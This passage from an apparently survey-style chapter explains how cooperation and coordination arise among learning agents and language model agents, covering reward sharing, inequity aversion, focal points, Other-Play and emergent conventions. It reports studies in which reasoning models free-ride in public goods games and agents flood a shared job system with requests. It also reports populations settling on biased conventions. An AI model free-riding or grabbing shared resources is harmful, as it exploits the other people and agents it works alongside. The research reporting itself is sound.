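Between the two thresholds, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. At w = 0.6, two equilibria have one agent defecting and scoring 5 while the other cooperates and scores 0. In a third, each agent cooperates with probability 0.5, and both score 2.25 on average. Moderate concern for the other agent therefore improves on mutual defection but does not bring about mutual cooperation.

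The order of the thresholds depends on the payoffs. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, compares the gain from defecting against a cooperator (5 − 3 = 2 here) with the loss from cooperating with a defector (1 − 0 = 1 here). If the loss is larger, the order reverses. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, an agent cooperates with a cooperator once w exceeds 0.4 and with a defector only once w exceeds 0.8. At w = 0.6, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one the agents reach depends on what they expect of each other. Hashidate proves a similar result for players who do not know how altruistic the other is, and concludes that cooperation depends less on altruism than on what players believe about each other's altruism. Cooperation can also collapse when players doubt correct beliefs. Hashidate did not test these mathematical results on people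 or programs.

Hashidate's formula adds a fraction α of the other player's payoff to one's own, as in the earlier example where each agent added half of the other's score. A value of w on the other scale corresponds to α = w/(2 − w), so the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 become 1/4 and 2/3.

Larger groups usually need more concern. Suppose N players each have 1 unit to keep or contribute, and the game multiplies all contributions by m, a number between 1 and N, and shares the result equally. A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back m/N, for a loss of (N − m)/N. The group's total rises by m − 1, so its average rises by (m − 1)/N. The player gains by contributing when

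w × (m − 1)/N > (1 − w) × (N − m)/N

which simplifies to w > (N − m)/(N − 1). With m = 2, the threshold is 2/3 for four players, 8/9 for ten and 98/99 for a hundred. In a large group, the reward that secures cooperation is thus almost a common reward, and nearly all the problems of credit assignment come back with it.

### The least reward that agents must transfer

A designer who trains all the agents can choose w freely. Agents that belong to different owners are another matter, because a self-interested agent has no reason to adopt a concern for others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose a contract instead. Each of n agents keeps a share s of the reward it actually earns and divides the rest equally among the others:

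rᵢ′ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

They then look for the largest s at which every agent does best by cooperating, whatever the others do. The arithmetic is the same as for mixing, with s = 1 − w(n − 1)/n. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent can keep just under 60% of its reward. In the public goods game, it can keep just under m/N. When m = 2, that limit is half with four players and a fifth with ten.

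Equal sharing can transfer more reward than cooperation requires. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a ring, where each can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next agent. Under equal sharing, each agent can keep at most 3/5 of its reward if they are to cooperate. If each one transfers reward only to the agent whose choice affects it, that share rises to 3/4. With ten agents, the share falls to 1/4 under equal sharing but stays at 3/4 with targeted transfers. Targeting makes no difference where every agent affects all the others equally. How much more reward agents must give up as a group grows therefore depends partly on who affects whom.

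The contract requires a currency that all the agents value equally and some way to enforce the agreement, such as a court, a program that makes the payments automatically, or agents that can inspect one another's code. Some agents may also refuse to sign because they expect to do better without the contract. In the game of Chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. With the payoffs that Willis and colleagues use, a player who thinks the other will give way expects to get 4 without a contract and 3 with one.

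In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the threshold for games with many steps, where it can't be read off a table. They trained selfish agents and then made them share more and more of their rewards. In one game, agents harvest apples that grow back only while some remain in the patch. Groups of two to four selfish agents kept their patches alive in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven picked every apple. An agent that picks the last apple gets all of the benefit but bears only a fraction of the harm, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows.

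Sharing raised the group's reward abruptly. In one of the seven-agent games, the group earned 295 on average when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%. Further sharing brought no improvement. The agents could therefore stop well short of a fully common reward, under which each would have kept only a seventh of its own reward.

### Guilt, envy and target shares

Mixing gives a point the same weight whether it goes to the richest agent or the poorest. Inequity aversion, a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, penalises differences instead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it to learning agents. For N agents with rewards r₁ to r_N, agent i maximises

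Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other agents j. The α term lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead of it, and the β term does so when it is ahead of them. The researchers loosely call these envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects alone now gets 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if β exceeds 0.4. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets −5α, which is always less than the 1 from mutual defection. An agent with β above 0.4 therefore cooperates only with cooperators, whereas an agent with a high enough w cooperates with everyone.

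Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents pick too many nearby. Because rewards arrive at different moments, the researchers compared agents by running totals that gave recent rewards more weight. Agents whose rewards included no penalty for earning more or less than the others did badly in both games.

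Five agents with guilt solved Cleanup, and two of them did most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but it worked much better than guilt in Harvest. One envious agent in five was enough, because the agents could fine one another and the envious one fined those that over-harvested. The fines used up a large part of what the group gained. When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that guilt and envy help partly by immediately penalizing actions whose harm comes much later, which makes the link between the action and the harm easier to learn.

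Social value orientation, an idea from psychology, gives each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the actual division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent receives its own reward minus k × |target angle − θ|, where k sets how much the target matters. An agent with a target of 0° is selfish, one with a target of 45° aims for equal rewards, and one with a target of 90° aims for the others to receive everything. Psychologists also recognise a competitive orientation, which McKee and colleagues left out. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes it as maximising the gap between one's own results and other people's.

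Populations of 30 agents trained on Cleanup and a version of Harvest, with five agents playing together at a time. The equality score runs from 0, when one agent receives everything, to 1, when all agents receive the same amount.

| Targets in the population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
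| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists earned high total rewards, but a few agents collected most of the apples. Every agent aimed to leave the reward to others, so the group could earn anything only if some agents failed to do so.

McKee and colleagues credit the success of the mixed populations to their diversity. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because they never trained a population in which every agent had a target of 75°. At an average of 45°, where they trained both mixed and uniform populations, the mixed ones earned 764 against 666 in Harvest and 6 against 1 in Cleanup. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment better supports giving agents strong concern for others' rewards, short of pure altruism.

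### Moral rewards for language models

These experiments used small neural networks that learned each game from scratch. A language model already has habits that training has to change. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One version received a utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' payoffs. Another received a deontological (duty-based) reward, which penalized it for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated. The utilitarian model cooperated whatever its opponent did, while the deontological one mostly answered defection with defection. Moral rewards also led a model that had learned to play selfishly to give up that strategy, and some of the new behaviour carried over to other simple games.

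Other researchers have since found that language models can learn such preferences by other methods. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o learned from examples of the best choices for either a selfish player or a moral one. The moral player partly judges an action by what would happen if the other player did the same. In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning shifted a model towards utilitarian or deontological choices in written dilemmas, and the shift carried over to dilemmas outside the training set. Training towards virtue ethics worked less well.

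Recent models are given a social value orientation as a description rather than as a reward. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that models conditioned in this way behaved more like people in a sequential dilemma. However, a group of agents that behaves more like people does not necessarily earn more. The findings on guilt, envy and mixed populations still come from experiments with small networks, and the transfer thresholds come from such experiments and from mathematical analysis.

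More capable models still need such rewards. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games. Similarly, recent models tend to defect when prompted to maximise their own points.

### What the group total should be

Most of these methods treat the sum of all rewards as the group's interest. That is reasonable when one company runs every agent for one purpose. When the agents serve different people, maximizing the sum can leave one person with nothing. For example, if two agents can bring about results of either (10, 0) or (4, 4) for their respective users, maximizing the sum selects (10, 0).

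| Measure | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | (10, 0) |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Product | 0 | 16 | (4, 4) |

The economist John Harsanyi defended adding up users' results by imagining someone who has an equal chance of being either user. That person would expect 5 from (10, 0) and 4 from (4, 4). The case for the sum is stronger if users can pay each other, because the first user can give half of the 10 to the second and leave both with 5. But a sum makes sense only if both users' results are in comparable units. If the second user's agent reports in units half the size, (4, 4) becomes (4, 8), and its total rises from 8 to 12, which is more than the 10 from the first outcome.

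Using the minimum follows an argument by the philosopher John Rawls that a society should do the best it can for its worst-off members. It protects the second user, who would gain nothing from (10, 0) and would have little reason to send an agent into the group. But it ignores the results of everyone except the worst-off user. By this measure (4, 4) is better than (1,000, 3), even though switching from the first to the second would gain the first user 996 and lose the second user only 1.

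The product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which measures each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement. Each user's agent can report in any units, because changing them multiplies every product by the same factor. The product also allows some inequality. It ranks (9, 2), worth 18, above (4, 4), worth 16, while the minimum ranks (4, 4) higher. Its weakness is that the ranking depends on what each user would get without an agreement. If both would get 0, (10, 0) has a product of 0 and ranks below (4, 4). If both would lose 10, the gains become (20, 10) and (14, 14), with products of 200 and 196, so (10, 0) ranks higher.

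A single formula covers all three measures. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives agents the utility

u = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is the weight on the agent's own reward and ρ controls fairness. With equal weights, ρ = 1 ranks outcomes by their sum, values close to 0 rank them by their product, and very large negative values rank them by their minimum. An agent with equal weights prefers (10, 0) to (4, 4) only if ρ is above about 0.76. Powers like these do not work properly for negative rewards, so the method calculates the utility of gains and losses separately.

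The choice of measure also affects whether agents can reach a good outcome at all. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma receive the group measure as their reward, the results are:

| Outcome | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| One defects | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The sum removes the dilemma, as in the earlier example. With the minimum or the product, however, an agent that cooperates with a defector lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is an equilibrium again even though the agents share an objective.

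A contract can separate how to obtain cooperation from who gets what. Willis and colleagues take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, then triple one player's rewards so that it gives 9 and 3. The payments that make cooperation worthwhile leave the players with 6 and 2, and 4 undistributed. The 4 cannot all go back to the richer player, because defecting would then be worthwhile again. If the poorer player receives it, both end up with 6, and the richer player may object that it brought in three times as much. The researchers suggest that a neutral third party, which they call the lawyer, pay out the remainder only to players who cooperated. If each received 2, the players would end up with 8 and 4. The researchers leave open which split is fair.

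When agents serve different people, the sum is therefore easiest to defend if the people who lose receive compensation. Without compensation, the product or the minimum is a better guide to what all the users could accept, although agents may find either one harder to reach.

### Selfish partners

An agent with w = 0.9 cooperates with a selfish partner every time. The partner scores 5, and the agent's user gets 0. The agent's mixed reward is 2.25, more than the 1 it would receive for defecting, so further training on the same reward won't correct the behaviour.

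With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no value of the weight w makes agents cooperate reliably with each other without letting a defector exploit them. Reliable cooperation needs w above 0.8, but a defector can exploit the agents once w passes 0.4. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, any value between 0.4 and 0.8 allows mutual cooperation without rewarding a defector. Before choosing w, a designer needs to know whether the temptation to defect is greater than the risk of being the only cooperator.

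Learning agents show the same weakness. Hughes and colleagues call their agents with guilt "quite exploitable", because groups did well in Cleanup only when most members had guilt. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites similar findings that ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but also made them easier to exploit. For example, the utilitarian model that Tennant and colleagues trained kept cooperating with opponents that defected. Users who compare only individual scores would then have a reason to switch to selfish agents, even though a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors.

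One response is to make an agent's concern for others depend on how they behave. The deontological agent incurs a penalty only for defecting against a cooperator, and an inequity-averse agent in the prisoner's dilemma prefers mutual defection to being exploited. Both agents need to see what their partners do, and Willis and colleagues point out that shirking can be hard to detect. Such an agent may also start a series of retaliations if it mistakes an accident for defection.

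A binding contract works even with a selfish partner. If B has agreed to pass on half of its reward, defecting against a cooperator leaves it with 2.5, while mutual cooperation leaves it with 3. A has to judge only whether B will transfer the reward, not whether B cares about A. However, the contract protects A only if B signs it, and B has no reason to sign if it expects A to cooperate anyway.

Developers can also train agents to take account of how their partners learn. Standard reinforcement learning treats a partner as a fixed part of the environment, and in social dilemmas it often leads both agents to defect. The Advantage Alignment algorithm instead makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit its partner when their past interactions have gone well for the agent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to language models in three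 two-player dilemmas, one of which required them to negotiate in words. The models earned higher joint payoffs and still resisted greedy partners. These results are for pairs, in which a greedy agent bears the full effect of its partner's response. In a larger group, it would bear only part of that effect unless the others could penalize it individually.

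## Choosing the same plan when several are equally good

Agents that all want the same result can still fail to get it, because several joint plans may be equally good and each agent has to guess which one the others will follow. The philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a phone call that cuts out. If both people call back, they both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls. Exactly one of them needs to call, and it doesn't matter which.

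Working out the best reply doesn't settle who should call. Each person should call if the other will wait, and wait if the other will call. But what the other will do depends on what they expect the first person to do, so the reasoning is circular.

Lewis thought that people settle on the same plan by agreeing beforehand, following a precedent or choosing a plan that stands out. In Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange once cut off local calls after three minutes, residents came to expect the original caller to call back. Each success gave them more reason to expect it again, and the habit became a convention. Agents that have never met have no precedents of their own, so if they also can't talk first, they need some plan to stand out.

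### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling called a plan that stands out in this way a focal point. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner's answer, and 36 said heads, although matching on tails would have been just as good.

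Researchers measure this kind of success with the coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random gave the same answer. For Schelling's coin question, the index is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or about 0.75, compared with 0.5 for people who choose at random. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and Schelling's group scores about 1.5.

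Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used this measure to compare more than 20 language models with people. They took 28 multiple-choice questions from experiments that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had run in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told just to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. On those questions, the models favoured centrally placed options, while people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

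More reasoning did not help the agents choose the same option, and sometimes it made them less likely to. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on its list, which was not the same for every agent because the researchers had shuffled the lists. Models from the same family matched each other much more often than unrelated models did, which suggests that much of the agreement comes from shared habits and little from thinking about the partner.

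### Hi-Lo and team reasoning

It seems that the problem should disappear when one plan is better than the others. The Hi-Lo game shows that it doesn't, at least in theory. Two players each choose High or Low without communicating:

| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria, even though almost everyone finds High the obvious choice. If A thinks B will choose High with probability p, High earns A 2p on average and Low earns 1 − p, so High is the better choice for A only if p is above 1/3. The payoffs do not determine p. If each player expects the other to choose Low, each does best by choosing Low, and both expectations are correct. Giving the players a common reward changes nothing, because they already have one.

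The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued that people solve Hi-Lo by asking "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the other will do?" A player who reasons as a member of a team finds the joint plan that is best for the team and does their part in it. Two Highs earn more than two Lows, so each player chooses High. Neither player has to predict the other's choice, so their reasoning doesn't become circular.

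Bacharach also allowed that some members may fail to reason this way. Suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability q and otherwise chooses Low. If team reasoners choose High, the players earn 2 when both reason as a team, 1 when neither does and 0 when only one does, for an average of 2q² + (1 − q)². If team reasoners choose Low, the players always earn 1. Choosing High is therefore better for the team only if q is above 2/3.

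Critics reply that individual reasoning can also lead to High. Suppose A thinks that B chooses at random. High then earns A an average of 1 and Low earns 0.5, so A chooses High. A player who expects A to reason like this also chooses High, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning. In a version called cognitive hierarchy theory, players expect others to reason at a mixture of levels. Both versions start with a player who chooses without reasoning, but two players who know each other to be rational have no reason to expect such a player. Bardsley and colleagues ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham to compare team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory. One experiment supported the first theory and the other supported the second, so people may use different methods in different settings.

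John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the alternatives. Defenders of team reasoning object that, although this rule leads to the right choice, it gives an individual no reason to follow it.

A more practical difficulty is knowing when to reason as a team. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that asks "what should we do?" will cooperate, and a selfish partner can exploit it. Sugden answers that members should do their part only if they have reason to think the others will too. But then each agent's choice again depends on what it expects of the others, which team reasoning was meant to avoid. Team reasoning also cannot break ties. In the case of the dropped phone call, it shows that one person should call and the other should wait, but not who should do which.

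The debate over how people reach High matters less for AI agents than it does in psychology, because a designer can program an agent to look for the best joint plan. But a designer working alone can't ensure that agents built by other people will pick the same one.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same lever, both receive its payoff, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The levers have no labels or positions to make one of the nine stand out.

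Two strangers who choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1 match one time in nine, for an average payoff of about 0.11. If both pick the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time. They would still do better with the tenth lever if it paid only 0.12. Mixing the two strategies doesn't help. If each stranger picks the tenth lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the average payoff is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest at p = 1.

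Self-play, the usual way of training cooperative agents, leads to the wrong lever. An agent practises with copies of itself, and when training succeeds, they soon settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, never the one that pays 0.9. This earns them the maximum in training. But a second developer's agent, trained the same way, probably settles on a different lever, so the two agents usually get nothing when they meet.

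Hu and colleagues' algorithm, Other-Play, removes the agents' ability to rely on arbitrary choices. It needs a list of the problem's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the situation and the actions that leave the rewards and everything else unchanged. Self-play looks for the pair of policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected reward J(π¹, π²). Other-Play looks for

π* = arg max E_φ[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

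where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In practice, each agent sees its own random relabelling in every training episode.

In the lever game, the relabellings shuffle the nine equal levers, so two agents that have both learned to pull "lever 3" choose the same lever only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the only one with its payoff, so the shuffle never moves it. Agents that choose it always match, and trial and error therefore favours it. Hu and colleagues proved that when two developers both use Other-Play, neither can do better by switching methods, and that no other pair of training methods with this property earns more. The proof assumes that the developers know the same symmetries and share no labels that could serve as focal points.

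### Agents that trained apart

The researchers also tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25, and they learn about their own cards from a limited supply of hints about colour and number. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffled them during training. The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and compared how well each agent played with its training partner and with the other 11:

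| Training | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All the agents seemed equally good when they played with their training partners, but the self-play agents failed with partners they hadn't trained with because they had developed private codes. For example, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction, an extra task in which agents learn to predict whether a card is playable, helped slightly more on its own than Other-Play did, perhaps because it ties an agent's play to facts about the cards. Using both gave the best results.

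Other-Play did not eliminate private codes. One agent learned to treat a hint of any colour as an instruction to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours has no effect on this code because it treats them all alike.

In a small test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and scored higher with the Other-Play agent on 15 of the 20 decks. None of them had trained with Other-Play, so avoiding arbitrary codes seems to help even with partners who don't use the same method.

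Much of the later research tries to do without a list of symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding a problem's symmetries is computationally hard. They instead trained a chain of agents, each learning to respond to the one below it, and obtained competitive scores with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar method without success, but Cui and colleagues made it work by training all the levels at once. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play beyond swapping labels to a wider class of symmetries, which agents can learn.

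Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners, so that no single habit works with all of them. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) produce this variety by blocking some of the game's states during training. Each blocked version exposes the agent to different, often poor, partner behaviour. Their agents also played well with people.

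Language models could also use the meanings of words and names as focal points. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that frontier models made poor use of these meanings. The models struggled even in very simple games, mainly because they did not understand the coordination problem well and reasoned poorly about their partners' beliefs.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports a much better result with newer models than the generation Hayler and colleagues used, which included GPT-5.2. The coding agents had the explicit objective of scoring well with unfamiliar partners, although during training they could test their play only with copies of themselves. They achieved the best results so far in the kitchen game Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai. The two papers also used different tasks and set-ups, so the improvement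 cannot all be credited to the models. Given both results, it is unsafe to assume that language models can't coordinate with strangers, or that they will do so without being asked.

### How conventions arise among language models

Agents that meet repeatedly can work out a shared choice over several attempts. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a group settles on a convention using the naming game, which researchers had earlier run with people. In the main version, 24 copies of a language model meet in random pairs, and the two agents in each pair choose one of ten letters at the same time. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they don't, each loses 50. An agent remembers its last five encounters. Its prompt does not mention that it belongs to a group, so it has a reason to match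 its current partner but not to seek a letter that everyone uses.

The groups still agreed on a letter. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same one by about the 15th round. Groups using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

The agents mostly repeated successful choices and abandoned failed ones. In a version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a successful first encounter and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. Two agents that met only each other would therefore usually swap letters after a mismatch and fail to match again. Random pairing breaks up this pattern, and once one letter is slightly more common, agents that use it succeed more often and keep it.

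All 40 Llama 3.1 groups settled on the letter M, even though individual agents chose Q and M about equally often in their first encounter. The preference came from how agents responded to their memories. After two particular failures, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 55% of the time. When the letters in its memory were swapped, it chose Q only 15% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 55% of the time. Testing a single agent with no history would not have revealed this bias.

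The researchers then tested how firmly a group held to its convention. They started with a group that agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other:

| Model | Size of group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
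| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%, but the threshold varies among language models. One stubborn agent in 48 could move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without outside pressure. Each figure comes from only 3 to 10 runs, on models from 2023 and 2024, so the range is more informative than any one number.

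A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), recorded how four models respond to every possible memory and used the results to simulate much larger groups. Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents had to settle on "White" or "African", groups of 3 chose "African" 60% of the time, compared with 72% for groups of 10 and 98% for groups of 100. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

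Different models often settled on different words. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his". Two companies could therefore each find that their own agents agree reliably, and discover the mismatch only when those agents interact.

### A thousand agents

In August 2026, news outlets reported that 1,000 AI agents had reached agreement without being told to. They were describing De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title. In the study, each agent holds one of two meaningless opinions, and the group starts evenly split. One agent at a time sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses again. The agents have no memory and receive no reward for agreeing.

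For most of the ten models, one formula described the choices well. Let m be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so that a group of 50 split 30 to 20 has m = 0.2. An agent then chooses the majority opinion with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. With β = 1, an agent facing the 30–20 split chooses the majority opinion 60% of the time. Since 60% of the group already holds that opinion, the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3, the agent chooses it 77% of the time, and the majority grows quickly. A lasting majority therefore needs β above 1. For every last agent to agree within a reasonable time, β has to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

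For most models, β fell as the list grew longer, which limited the size of group that could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people who can hold together as an informal group. The comparison is loose because the agents only had to follow a majority shown in their prompt.

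The cause of the limit is disputed. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and concluded that agents have trouble seeing a narrow majority in a long list. The agents followed a 75–25 majority perfectly at every size. De Marzo and colleagues had earlier found little difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, and attributed the weakening to the social framing of the prompt. The naming game fits the perceptual explanation, since its agents only have to read their own last few encounters and very large groups usually still agree.

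Agreement of this kind can also be hard to undo. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up in which a few stubborn agents converted a group to a new opinion, and the group kept it after the researchers removed those agents. De Marzo told Dolan that following the majority "says nothing about division of labor", which is where similar agents have the most trouble.

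### When agents need to choose differently

Similar agents can choose the same thing more easily than they can choose different things. Suppose two copies of a program face two jobs, and each independently takes job A with probability p. They choose the same job with probability p² + (1 − p)², which reaches 1 if p is 0 or 1. They split the jobs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. Being more intelligent doesn't raise that limit on a single attempt if the copies are identical, see the same situation and cannot communicate.

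Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the general result. When N agents choose independently from K jobs using the same probabilities, the chance that they all choose different jobs is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

For ten agents and ten jobs this is about 0.00036, or one attempt in 2,800.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a computer game. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 of them named theirs "mvp-game-loop". Two agents drawn at random from the group would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time, although the number of possible names was practically unlimited. The agents needed different names, so the agreement that would have been impressive in one of Schelling's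 matching games was a problem here.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity that agents show by default from similarity they adopt because they are rewarded for matching. The similarity in the branch names is the default kind, since the agents had no reward for matching.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a shared system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for access up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The agents' similarity was only part of the cause. Each agent could also gain by asking more often than the others, which makes the queue partly a social dilemma. But a more varied group might have included some agents that waited, while these all made the same bad choice at once. Anthropic expects agents in the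 wider world to vary more, because they will have different histories and developers.

Adding randomness only partly solves the problem. Yuan and colleagues tested pairs of agents that had to collect coloured balls without communicating. Some balls required exactly one agent and others required both. With no randomness in their output, the agents never completed a task that required them to split up, because after each collision both changed their choices in the same way. More randomness sometimes separated them, but it also made them choose different balls when they needed to choose the same one.

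The agents' predictions of their partners' choices were more than 90% accurate when both needed the same ball, but about 30% accurate when they needed different ones. An agent that imagines its copy choosing the red ball switches to the blue one, and the copy also switches to blue.

Unlike these agents, the phone users of Oberlin had a rule based on a difference between them that both could see. In the ball task, agents named "Leader" and "Follower" still collided because the names did not determine who should take which ball. Yuan and colleagues therefore had each agent first work out whether a target needed one agent or several, then divide the work for the whole team and take the share that matched its role. Across their ball, survey and search tasks, agents using this method succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted their partners. The method works best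 when the agents reason alike, because they are then likely to divide the work in the same way.

Communication can also lead similar agents to make different choices, though not reliably. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in software. The agents came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. But when a group that could also communicate had to create "something impressive", more than half the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. In the game-building experiments, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

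## Telling language model agents to pursue a group goal

Most people who deploy language model agents don't train them, so they write the group's goal into the prompt, such as "maximise the team's total revenue". Even if every agent adopts that goal, the prompt still doesn't specify how agents should work with their team-mates, including when to warn them of a problem or whether to rely on what they report.

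### What a team needs besides a goal

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic follow the same signs but are not a team. In the convoy, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Even if each driver intends to do their part and knows that the other does too, the convoy can break up early. If A turns out not to know where B lives, the goal is impossible, and nothing stops A from speeding off. If B recognises a street, the goal is achieved, and B may pull over without telling A.

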